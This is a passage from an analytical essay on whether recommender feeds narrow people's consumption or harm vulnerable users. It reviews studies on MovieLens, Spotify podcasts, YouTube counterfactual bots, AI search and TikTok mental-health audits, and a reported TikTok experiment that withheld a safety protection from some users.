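To show that a recommender narrowed someone's consumption, researchers have to compare what the person consumed with what they would have consumed without it, and a viewing log contains only the former. Suppose a person goes from eight effective topics to five in a year. The log would be the same whether they would otherwise have stayed at eight, in which case the recommender reduced their consumption by three topics, or fallen to four, in which case it added one.

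Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that ordinary audits have the same limitation. An account that follows every recommendation may end up with biased content, but a similar user who ignored the recommendations might have ended up with content just as biased. The TikTok audits also can't show a change in taste, because the researchers fixed the bots' interests in advance. A gaming bot was set to prefer only gaming videos, so its feed was always broader than that interest.

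Researchers can approximate the missing comparison by studying how people who follow recommendations differ from people who don't. Nguyen (2014) describes such a study of MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. The researchers left out each user's first 15 ratings and the three months after them, then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. "Followers" had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and "ignorers" in none. The study used tags describing the films' content to measure how similar the films in each block were.

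In both groups, users' film choices became less varied over time, but the choices of those who followed recommendations narrowed less. The recommendations themselves also became narrower, though Nguyen, Hui and their colleagues describe this change as slight. The smaller narrowing among followers surprised the researchers and is still one of the main pieces of evidence against the filter bubble. But users decided whether to follow recommendations, and people who like to explore may be more willing to do so. The difference between the groups may therefore come from the users rather than the recommendations.

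Anderson and colleagues' findings on Spotify seem to contradict this. They computed separate generalist–specialist scores for each user's "organic" listening, such as searches and the user's own collections, and "programmed" listening, such as radio and personalised playlists. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening. Users whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to shift from programmed to organic listening.

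The two studies make different comparisons, so both results can be correct. The MovieLens study compares how much different people narrowed over time, while the main Spotify result compares two parts of the same person's listening in one month. The Spotify result is only an association, as Anderson and colleagues stress. People may choose a playlist when they want more of the same and search when they want something different.

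Among highly active Spotify subscribers, specialists left within a year at a rate 3 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists at a rate 7 points below it. If people whose listening narrows are also more likely to leave, a long-term study of those who stayed will underestimate narrowing.

### What experiments have found

Random assignment prevents people from choosing their own group. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a randomised experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each user's home screen suggested ten podcasts. For about half the users, a model chose the podcasts using their music history. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

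Personalised suggestions increased the number of people who played a podcast by 36%. Among those who did, the entropy of podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions than with popular ones. Among all users, it was 21% higher, because people who play nothing have an entropy of zero and personalised suggestions reduced their number. With 36% more listeners and 11.5% less entropy per listener, the average across all users should rise by about 20% (1.36 × 0.885 ≈ 1.20).

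The figure for listeners is more relevant to narrowing, but the groups compared are no longer fully random, because the personalised suggestions attracted people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever kind of suggestion they received, and found a similar fall of 11.3%.

This is the best evidence that personalisation can narrow what an individual consumes, but it has limitations. Both groups received recommendations, so the experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, not with no recommendations. The suggestions also disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast. Finally, the study measured only podcasts, and someone who had only listened to music before trying a gardening podcast may have broadened their listening overall.

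The way the study counted categories may also have contributed to the result. It divided each play equally among the categories the podcast's creator had chosen. One play of a podcast with four categories therefore has an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39, while a podcast with one category has an entropy of zero no matter how often it is played. If the personalised suggestions included more podcasts with a single category, entropy would fall even if listeners played as many different shows. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much this matters.

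Entropy was 17.7% lower for podcasts that people started from the home screen, where the suggestions appeared, but only 3.3% lower for those they found elsewhere in the app. After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank. This suggests that the recommendations changed what people played without much lasting effect on their tastes, though two weeks may be too short for tastes to change.

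Hosseinmardi and colleagues used "counterfactual bots" to separate YouTube's recommendations from users' own choices. They selected 125 viewing histories from a large American panel, most of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations, with one always choosing the top video in the sidebar, one choosing a random sidebar video and one choosing a random homepage video.

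The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the bot that copied the person. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots switched from mostly far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but persisted longer on the homepage.

These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube draws people into ever more extreme content, at least in 2021 and 2022, when the panel recorded the histories. They are weaker evidence about narrowing, because the study measured partisanship and not the range of topics. The real histories also came from people who were using YouTube with its recommender, so the study compared following only recommendations with following them some of the time. It did not test what people would have watched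 without a recommender.

To measure topics with the same design, researchers would only need to compute the effective number of topics in each bot's 60 videos. But random choices from the homepage would probably look broader than any real person's, so a rule that imitates how people choose would be a fairer test.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (September 2026) examines AI search, another way for algorithms to select content. The Washington Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers to see either ordinary search results or the same results below an AI-written answer that cited up to five articles. Readers who got AI answers had about one more effective topic on average when every answer that appeared on the screen counted as consumption. When the researchers counted only the articles that readers opened, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

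The broadening was therefore mainly in exposure, and the data do not show how much of each answer people read. Part of the broadening may also come from how the researchers assigned topics. They gave each answer the average topic shares of the articles it cited, so a single answer could count as covering several subjects. The size of the gain also depends on the topic model. When the researchers refitted the model with a different random seed, the gain fell from 0.97 effective topics to 0.32, though it was still statistically significant.

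The experiment shows that adding an algorithm to a website does not have to narrow what people see. It is weak evidence about TikTok or YouTube, because the readers in this study had typed in a question and a feed chooses videos without one.

### The case that people narrow themselves

Critics of the filter bubble hypothesis argue that people narrow their own consumption as they learn what they like, and that recommendations slow this process by showing them things they would not have found. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates how this could happen. The simulated users are unsure which items they will enjoy, and they learn about similar items from each one they try. Someone who enjoys a crime novel learns that they would probably enjoy others, but learns little about travel books. Unfamiliar areas remain risky, so users stay close to what they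 know. Recommendations make exploring less risky by giving users information about items unlike those they have tried.

Some evidence from real users supports this view. Consumption narrowed more among MovieLens users who ignored recommendations than among those who followed them. Viewing on the streaming service AbemaTV narrowed by one of two measures, even though the service had no recommender at the time. The diversity of people's listening on Spotify was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart, which suggests that much of it depends on the person. Holtz and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in which introducing a recommender left the diversity of individual consumption unchanged or slightly raised it.

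This evidence strongly suggests that falling diversity alone is not enough to blame a recommender. People's consumption can narrow without one, so one might expect someone's viewing history to become less diverse either way.

Another common but much weaker argument for this view is that users must be responsible for the narrowing because their clicks are often more concentrated than their recommendations, as in Park's audit of a news app. But choosing from a feed according to one's preferences usually produces a narrower selection than the feed itself, even if the feed has already narrowed. In the football example with a reserve of one third, football makes up 28% of the feed and 31% of consumption, but without the feedback loop it would have made up only 23% of consumption. The recommender therefore caused most of the increase from 20% to 31%, which cannot be seen by comparing clicks with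 recommendations.

The simulation by Aridor and colleagues and the football example lead to opposite conclusions because they assume different things about what recommendations contain. In the simulation, recommendations inform people about items they don't know. In the football example, the feed mostly repeats what the viewer already watches. Real recommenders do both, in proportions that probably differ between platforms and between users. Neither model can settle the question without data on how often a recommendation introduces someone to a new topic and how often they go on to watch more of it.

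A holdout group could provide the missing comparison. A platform would withhold personalised recommendations from a random group of users for several months and compare the topics they watched with everyone else's. The comparison would need count matching, and it would need to include people who left the platform or watched much less, since a less appealing feed could drive some users away.

### One person or the whole audience

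Some studies that seem to disagree about narrowing measure different things. Holtz and colleagues illustrate this with four users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, so individual diversity has risen and a study of individuals would report broadening. But the audience as a whole consumes only two different items instead of four, so aggregate diversity has fallen and a study of total sales would report concentration.

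The opposite happened in the podcast experiment, where individual listeners' consumption became narrower while differences between listeners grew by 6%. The table compares the studies that measured both changes.

| Study | Comparison | Range of one person's consumption | Audience as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues (simulation) | Recommendations or none | Wider | People more alike |
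| Lee and Hosanagar | Recommender or none | Unchanged or wider | Less diverse in total |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised or popular suggestions | Narrower | People less alike |
| *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* | Search with or without AI answers | Wider, but no clear change in articles opened | People more alike, more diverse in total |

The choice of comparison group explains some of the disagreement. In the podcast experiment, everyone in the control group of the same age group, gender and country saw the same ten popular shows, so replacing these with personal suggestions was almost bound to make people less alike. Lee and Hosanagar compared people who had a recommender with people who had none. In that comparison, a recommender that often suggests popular products can make people more alike than if they searched on their own. Holtz and colleagues also point out that the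 two experiments used different algorithms and measures. Earlier work typically measured how sales were spread across products, while theirs measured categories of content.

The AI search experiment shows that readers can become more alike while the audience as a whole becomes more diverse. The average similarity between two readers' topics rose from 0.026 to 0.068, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions, while the effective number of topics for all readers combined rose from 44.4 to 46.4. This can happen because the AI answers gave readers more information on both widely read and less popular topics. Similarity also rose partly because the study counted any pair that included a reader with no recorded topics as having zero similarity, and the group with AI answers had fewer such readers.

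## Whether narrow consumption is harmful fixation

Someone whose viewing has narrowed is not necessarily worse off, whether a recommender or their own choices caused it. Wang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of fixation, which is harmful by definition. The definition refers to harm to how a person thinks, feels and lives, but a viewing history shows only what they watched and when.

### What fixation means in psychology

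Wang and colleagues, following Dielenberg (2024), define fixation as an obsessive preoccupation that impairs thinking. Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether someone who has caused alarm may turn violent, also use the term, usually for a preoccupation with a person or a cause. Meloy and Rahman, who write for this field, regard many fixations, such as romantic love or a parent's devotion, as a normal part of life. They consider a fixation pathological only if it comes with a decline in social and working life.

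Both definitions of harmful fixation require impairment, but of different kinds. Someone convinced that a neighbour is spying on them may think about little else and still keep a job. That would fit Dielenberg's definition but perhaps not Meloy and Rahman's. Neither definition refers to how much a person watches or reads. This person's feed could be an even mix of cooking, football and news, so a score based on viewing would miss the fixation.

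Several other things can look like fixation in a viewing history:

- A strong interest can take up just as much of someone's viewing, but the person can still think about other things and stop when they need to.
- A habit is behaviour that a cue, such as a time or place, sets off with little thought. Someone who watches a chess video at 8 pm every evening may not think about chess for the rest of the day, even though their viewing is perfectly regular.
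- Problematic use is social media use that disrupts everyday life, for example sleep or school attendance, as Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, describe it. It concerns the use of a platform, whatever the subject. In court documents they examined, TikTok staff classed six hours a day as "objective harmful usage". Someone who spends six hours a day on a hundred topics has very diverse consumption but may still have a serious problem.

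### Four people with the same numbers

Suppose four people each have history A one week and history B the next. Each person's leading topic rises from 10 of 100 views to 55, and their viewing times match to the minute.

- A student has a chemistry exam on Friday and watches 55 chemistry lessons.
- A football fan watches 55 videos about a tournament.
- A patient who has just learned that she has diabetes watches 55 videos about it.
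- A teenager watches 55 videos in which people talk about despair.

All four fall from 10 effective topics to 5.35 and have the same HHI and burstiness. Their fixation scores are therefore identical, so no choice of weights or cut-off can separate the teenager from the fan.

A longer record would help a little. The student will probably stop watching chemistry lessons after the exam, and the fan will probably lose interest after the final. But persistence is an unreliable sign of fixation. A fan could follow the 2026 men's World Cup for all 39 days, while the longest period of fixation that Wang and colleagues report was 24 days. The patient's condition is lifelong, so she may have good reason to keep watching for years. Waiting for a longer record would also be most dangerous for the teenager, who may need help soon.

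Nor is the subject enough to tell who is at risk, because each of the four histories has both a harmless and a worrying explanation:

| Person | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Revises and stops after the exam | Replays lessons all night in a panic |
| Fan | Enjoys the matches with friends | Is trying to win back betting losses |
| Patient | Learns to manage the condition | Checks symptoms for hours or follows a false cure |
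| Teenager | Finds comfort in stories of recovery | Feels worse after every session and cannot stop |

### What a viewing history leaves out

To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to know what the videos convey, whether the viewer is distressed, whether they can stop watching, and what activities the viewing replaces.

The subject label "eating disorders" covers both videos that explain treatment and videos that make the illness look attractive. A researcher therefore needs a second label for each video's stance. Stance is harder to label than subject because irony, song lyrics and personal stories are easy to misread.

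The best way to measure distress is to ask people about it, ideally several times, so that researchers can compare each answer with the same person's earlier ones. A language model can estimate how sad a video is, but that doesn't measure the viewer's mood, since many people enjoy sad songs.

Loss of control means trying to cut down and failing. Platform records may contain traces of this, such as a time limit the user sets and then overrides, or a topic they mark as unwanted and later return to. These traces are only useful if the tools work. In *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, Jones (2026) reports on a lawsuit about "Algo Refresh", a TikTok tool that is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. New York's attorney general alleges that in 2023 TikTok gave a version that did nothing to thousands of people who turned the tool on, and compared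 their time on the site and advertising revenue with those of users who had the working version. If so, some users who seemed to relapse after a reset had never received a different feed. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

A change in topic shares can look like displacement of other topics even when there is none, because the shares always add up to 1. Suppose someone with history A watches their usual 100 videos and another 100 about football. Football then has 110 of 200 views, or 0.55, and each of the other nine topics has 10 of 200, or 0.05. These are the same shares as in history B, but the person has not cut back on any other topic. If the extra viewing displaced anything, it was something outside the platform, such as sleep, homework or time with friends.

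Night-time use is one possible sign of lost sleep. Chapman and Steinberg cite internal TikTok studies in which 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 am. IT-Online reports the European Commission's preliminary view that TikTok disregarded night-time use by minors and how often people open the app when it assessed the risk of compulsive use. But someone may be active at 1 am because a video kept them awake, because they already could not sleep, or because it was the school holidays.

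A weighted sum of these four kinds of information would not work well, because a very high concentration could make up for a complete absence of distress. It makes more sense to use concentration only to decide whom to ask about the rest. Even then, most of the people it picks out may be fine. Suppose 2% of users have a harmful fixation, and a score flags 60% of them and 4% of everyone else, roughly the rates the fixation score achieved against its annotators' labels. Of 10,000 users, it would flag 120 with a harmful fixation and 392 without one, so about three in four of the flags would be wrong.

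### What feeds show to people in distress

The concern about feeds is strongest for content that may be harmful in itself. The Washington Post's study of real TikTok histories suggested that mental health videos were harder to get rid of than videos about cats or politics. A recent audit tested how much of this content a feed contains under controlled conditions.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first seven days of January 2026 and collected 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases that expressed loneliness or depression, and the other half searched for help or advice. Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day, watching every video for about seven seconds while a language model checked whether it concerned mental health. The accounts in each half followed one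 of three rules, with five accounts per rule:

- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the others.
- Avoidant accounts skipped mental health videos and watched the others for another 25 seconds.
- Passive accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds.

Mental health videos made up about 45% of the feed for engaged accounts, 16% to 20% for passive accounts and 11% to 13% for avoidant ones. Search wording had little effect on these shares but affected which kind of mental health videos appeared. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones.

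The difference between engaged accounts and the rest is convincing, because it is large and the researchers controlled how the accounts behaved. The finding that avoidance never fully removes the topic is less certain. The language model's F1 score for recognising mental health videos was 0.77 in a check of 100 videos, and false alarms inflate the measured share most when the true share is small. For example, a model that finds 80% of the relevant videos and wrongly flags 8% of the others would have about that F1 score on these feeds. A measured share of 11% would then mean a true share of about 4%, and a measured share of 45% would mean about 51%.

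Jamie and colleagues also infer that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. The audit cannot show this, because every account made such a search. Some mental health videos would probably have appeared without the search, especially under a definition that includes coping strategies and general psychological well-being.

The "potentially harmful" category is also broad. Its largest parts were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", meaning pressure to stay cheerful whatever happens. Videos about suicide and self-harm appeared at slightly lower rates. The model's F1 score for potentially harmful videos was only 0.65, so the figures for this category are rougher than those for mental health as a whole.

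For its 2025 report *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole*, Amnesty International ran similar tests with three accounts in France set up as 13-year-olds. Its researchers watched the sad or mental health videos that appeared. Within 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely mental health videos, and within 45 minutes two of the accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts. Three accounts are too few to estimate how often feeds change this quickly.

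Audits that use artificial accounts can measure exposure but not harm, because the accounts have no mood. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths et al., 2024) compared about a million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without. The feeds of those with eating disorders contained 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more "toxic" eating disorder videos, though the second figure is so large partly because the comparison group saw very few such videos. The study shows that people who are already ill receive much more of the content most likely to hurt them. It does not show whether the content contributed to their illness or the illness led them to the content.

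### Whether the content causes the distress

A correlation between exposure and distress is the same whichever causes the other. Suppose that exposure to sad videos raises distress, with a strength of 0.5:

distress = 0.5 × exposure + other causes

If exposure and the other causes have equal variance and are unrelated, the correlation between exposure and distress is 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45. Now suppose instead that distressed people seek out sad videos and the videos do nothing to them:

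exposure = 0.5 × distress + other causes

The correlation is again 0.45, but removing one unit of exposure would lower distress by 0.5 if videos affect mood and would not change it if they don't.

Experiments can test separately whether browsing affects mood and whether mood affects browsing. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, first analysed the emotional tone of web pages people had visited and found that those with worse mental health browsed more negative pages. Kelly and Sharot then assigned participants to read either negative or neutral pages. Those who read negative pages reported a worse mood afterwards and chose more negative pages when they could browse freely. In another experiment, changing people's mood affected what they browsed. The studies included 1,145 people in total.

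The influence therefore runs both ways, at least over short periods, so distress and exposure can amplify each other. If each affects the other with a hypothetical strength of 0.5, an event that would by itself raise distress by 1 would raise it by 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.33. Kelly and Sharot's experiments do not show how strong this loop is over weeks in a feed that also adapts to the person. A temporary dip in mood after reading unpleasant pages is also not a mental illness.

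The table shows which designs can separate the two directions.

| Design | Exposure causes distress | Distress steers exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of people at one date | Cannot show it | Cannot show it |
| Repeated measurements of the same people | Suggestive | Suggestive |
| Random assignment of content | Can show it | Cannot show it by itself |
| Random assignment to a mood-changing task | Cannot show it by itself | Can show it |
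| Holdout group on a platform | Can show it, if researchers measure distress | Cannot show it by itself |
| Artificial accounts | Cannot show it | Can show only how the platform responds to behaviour |

Repeated measurements show which of two changes came first, but an outside event can still cause both. If a relationship ends on Monday, someone may watch break-up videos on Tuesday and feel worst on Wednesday. The break-up may have caused both the viewing and the low mood.

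Researchers could test whether videos about despair harm vulnerable teenagers by randomly assigning some of them to a feed with fewer of these videos. Assigning them to watch more would be unethical. Platforms are in the best position to run such a trial, since several already have rules that space out sensitive videos.

### Rules that space out sensitive themes

TikTok announced in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) that it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes such as extreme dieting, sadness or break-ups. It said it was doing this because such videos may be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". It was also working on recognising when someone is mostly watching videos on a theme such as loneliness or weight loss.

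YouTube has a similar policy for teenagers. Beser and Graham (2025) explain in *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* that it first covered videos that idealise certain body types and videos of intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube later added bad financial advice, dishonest or delinquent behaviour, and videos that encourage teenagers to ridicule others.

These rules depend on both content and repetition, unlike the fixation score, which depends only on repetition. They would not affect the football fan or the chemistry student but could change the teenager's feed. They might also space out videos that the teenager finds helpful, unless the platform can distinguish supportive videos from harmful ones.

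How much such a rule protects someone depends on the spacing it requires. If at least g other videos must appear between two videos on a theme, the theme's long-run share of the feed cannot exceed 1/(g + 1). A rule that only forbids two in a row allows a share of up to 50%, and one that requires four other videos in between allows up to 20%. TikTok's announcement doesn't give the spacing for sensitive themes, so an outsider cannot work out the limit.

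There is also little public evidence that the rules work. Chapman and Steinberg found that TikTok's 2025 risk report for the European Union lists the dispersion of borderline dieting content, nudity and "mental health narratives" among its safeguards but gives few details about effectiveness. According to the report, about 2.6 million EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025, but this figure doesn't show whether they saw less of what they wanted to avoid.

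Mental health videos made up 45% of what engaged accounts received in the January 2026 audit, which suggests that any limit on such videos as a whole was loose. This does not prove that TikTok's rule failed, because the rule may cover only some of the kinds of mental health video that the audit counted. According to RTÉ, the European Commission has been examining the "rabbit hole effect" on TikTok in an investigation that began in February 2024. Its February 2026 preliminary findings on addictive design do not determine the outcome.

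### The TikTok holdout

TikTok has already run the kind of comparison that could show whether spacing works. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential internal review in which TikTok staff described withholding the new protection from about 10% of US users, roughly 15 million people, to measure how the change affected use of the app. These users kept the older recommender. One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022.

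TikTok's staff examined the 7,563 videos he viewed in the last two weeks of his life. According to a letter to TikTok from two US senators, which Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published, 73% contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”* adds that the 73% did not break the rules. Removing prohibited videos would therefore have left most of this material in place, and the protection was meant to interrupt this kind of repetition.

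News reports give different dates for when TikTok withheld the protection. WSHU's *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (2026) dates it to December 2021, while the subheading of *Senadores de EE.UU. exigen respuestas a TikTok sobre un experimento “depravado”*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, puts it in 2023. The timeline in the senators' letter accounts for both dates. TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was testing the protection, placed the boy in the group without it in January 2022, and wrote its review in March 2023. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, dates his random selection to January 25. The letter relies on Bloomberg's reporting for the experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. The senators themselves asked TikTok when the experiment began and ended.

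The sources also differ on the size of the group. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, gives it as about 10% of the platform's users, but the letter specifies 10% of its US users, which fits the figure of 15 million.

TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and that it has since refined how it runs such tests. A spokesperson expressed sympathy for bereaved families and said the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users". Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that, after New York added the experiment to its lawsuit, TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep the original version during tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. In 2023, the company told Congress that it did not believe use of the platform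 had caused any user's suicide.

One person's history cannot show whether the videos contributed to his death or whether the protection would have prevented it. Suicide usually has several causes, and distress can influence which videos a person sees as well as result from them. Many of his searches were about sport and comedy, but he had also searched for songs about loneliness, and the internal review concluded that those songs had probably led TikTok to recommend more videos of the same kind. The case does show that a feed can contain mostly sad material for two weeks, and that TikTok knew of this risk when it left some users without the protection.

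### What the comparison could show

The senators asked TikTok for the full results, including any differences between the two groups. The results would be valuable because TikTok assigned users to the groups at random, so a later difference in exposure would be due to the protection and not to users' earlier distress or interest in sad videos.

The groups were also large enough to detect very small differences. If sensitive themes fill more than half of the feed for about 1% of users, then with 15 million people in one group and 135 million in the other, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be about 0.005 percentage points. With a holdout of 1.5 million, it would be about 0.016 points, still small enough to detect a rise from 1% to 1.02%. TikTok could therefore have tested whether the protection reduced exposure with far fewer than 15 million people in the holdout.

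The Next Web reports that the internal review recommended shrinking the group to under 1% of users and cutting the test from as long as a year to seven days. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team also criticised the size of the group and said the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. A seven-day test may miss an effect on distress that builds up slowly. But independent monitors can stop a clinical trial early if one group is clearly doing worse, and with groups this large, a difference in exposure would probably have been clear within days.

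Average exposure could hide the most important result, because the protection makes no difference to people who never see sensitive themes. A useful analysis would separate out people who were already watching many such videos before the test. It should not select people by what they watched during the test, because the protection affects that. If the protection works, only the most determined viewers in the protected group would still see many sad videos, and comparing them with the heaviest viewers in the other group would be misleading.

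According to Carville, the review describes the decision as a balance between safety and the ability to measure daily active users and other core metrics. If TikTok recorded only those metrics, the comparison could show whether the protection changed exposure and use of the app, but not whether people felt better. Daily use is a poor measure of well-being because someone may open the app less when they feel better or when they are too unwell to use it.

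The results also would not show whether recommender systems narrow consumption in general, because both groups had personalised feeds and the protection applied only to certain themes. But TikTok could compute the effective number of topics for each group to see whether spacing out sensitive themes broadens the rest of the feed or replaces one repeated theme with another.

### When a theme runs through many subjects

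A score built on subject clusters might have missed the pattern in the boy's feed. *The Headline Shook Me*, a blog post that reprints the Bloomberg article, lists the common themes in the 73% as survivors' accounts, mental health struggles, suicide awareness, and longing for a relationship or sadness over a break-up. These videos share a mood, but a system that sorts by subject could file them under health, relationships, music or personal stories.

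In the extreme case, no index based on topic shares can detect the theme. Suppose history A has ten videos in each of ten topics, and seven or eight videos in each topic express hopelessness, 73 in total. The top share is 0.10, HHI is 0.10 and the effective number of topics is 10, so consumption looks as broad as possible. If the researcher labels the same videos by theme, hopelessness has a share of 0.73, and HHI is at least 0.73² = 0.53.

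Wang and colleagues' method might do better than this, because their language model writes several phrases for each post, and one of them could be "loneliness" or "sadness". But the other phrases would reduce the mood's share of the total. If each post gets three phrases and only one names the mood, a theme present in 73% of posts accounts for 73/3, or about 24%, of all phrases. The clustering could also split this share among several clusters, as it did with cooking.

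Spacing rules can fail in the same way. A platform might treat sadness, loneliness and break-ups as separate themes and forbid two videos in a row on any one of them. A feed made up entirely of sad videos could still obey this rule by rotating through the three themes.

Researchers can fix this by labelling subject and theme separately and computing the theme's share across all subjects. A video of a sad song would then count as music by subject and as sadness by theme. Researchers have to choose the themes in advance, which requires judging what could be harmful. They also have to check the labels against human ones, since a model can easily mistake a song about recovery for one about despair. Even an accurate theme share measures only what someone watched. The teenager who finds comfort in stories of recovery and the one who feels worse after every session could have the same share, and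 researchers could tell them apart only by asking them.
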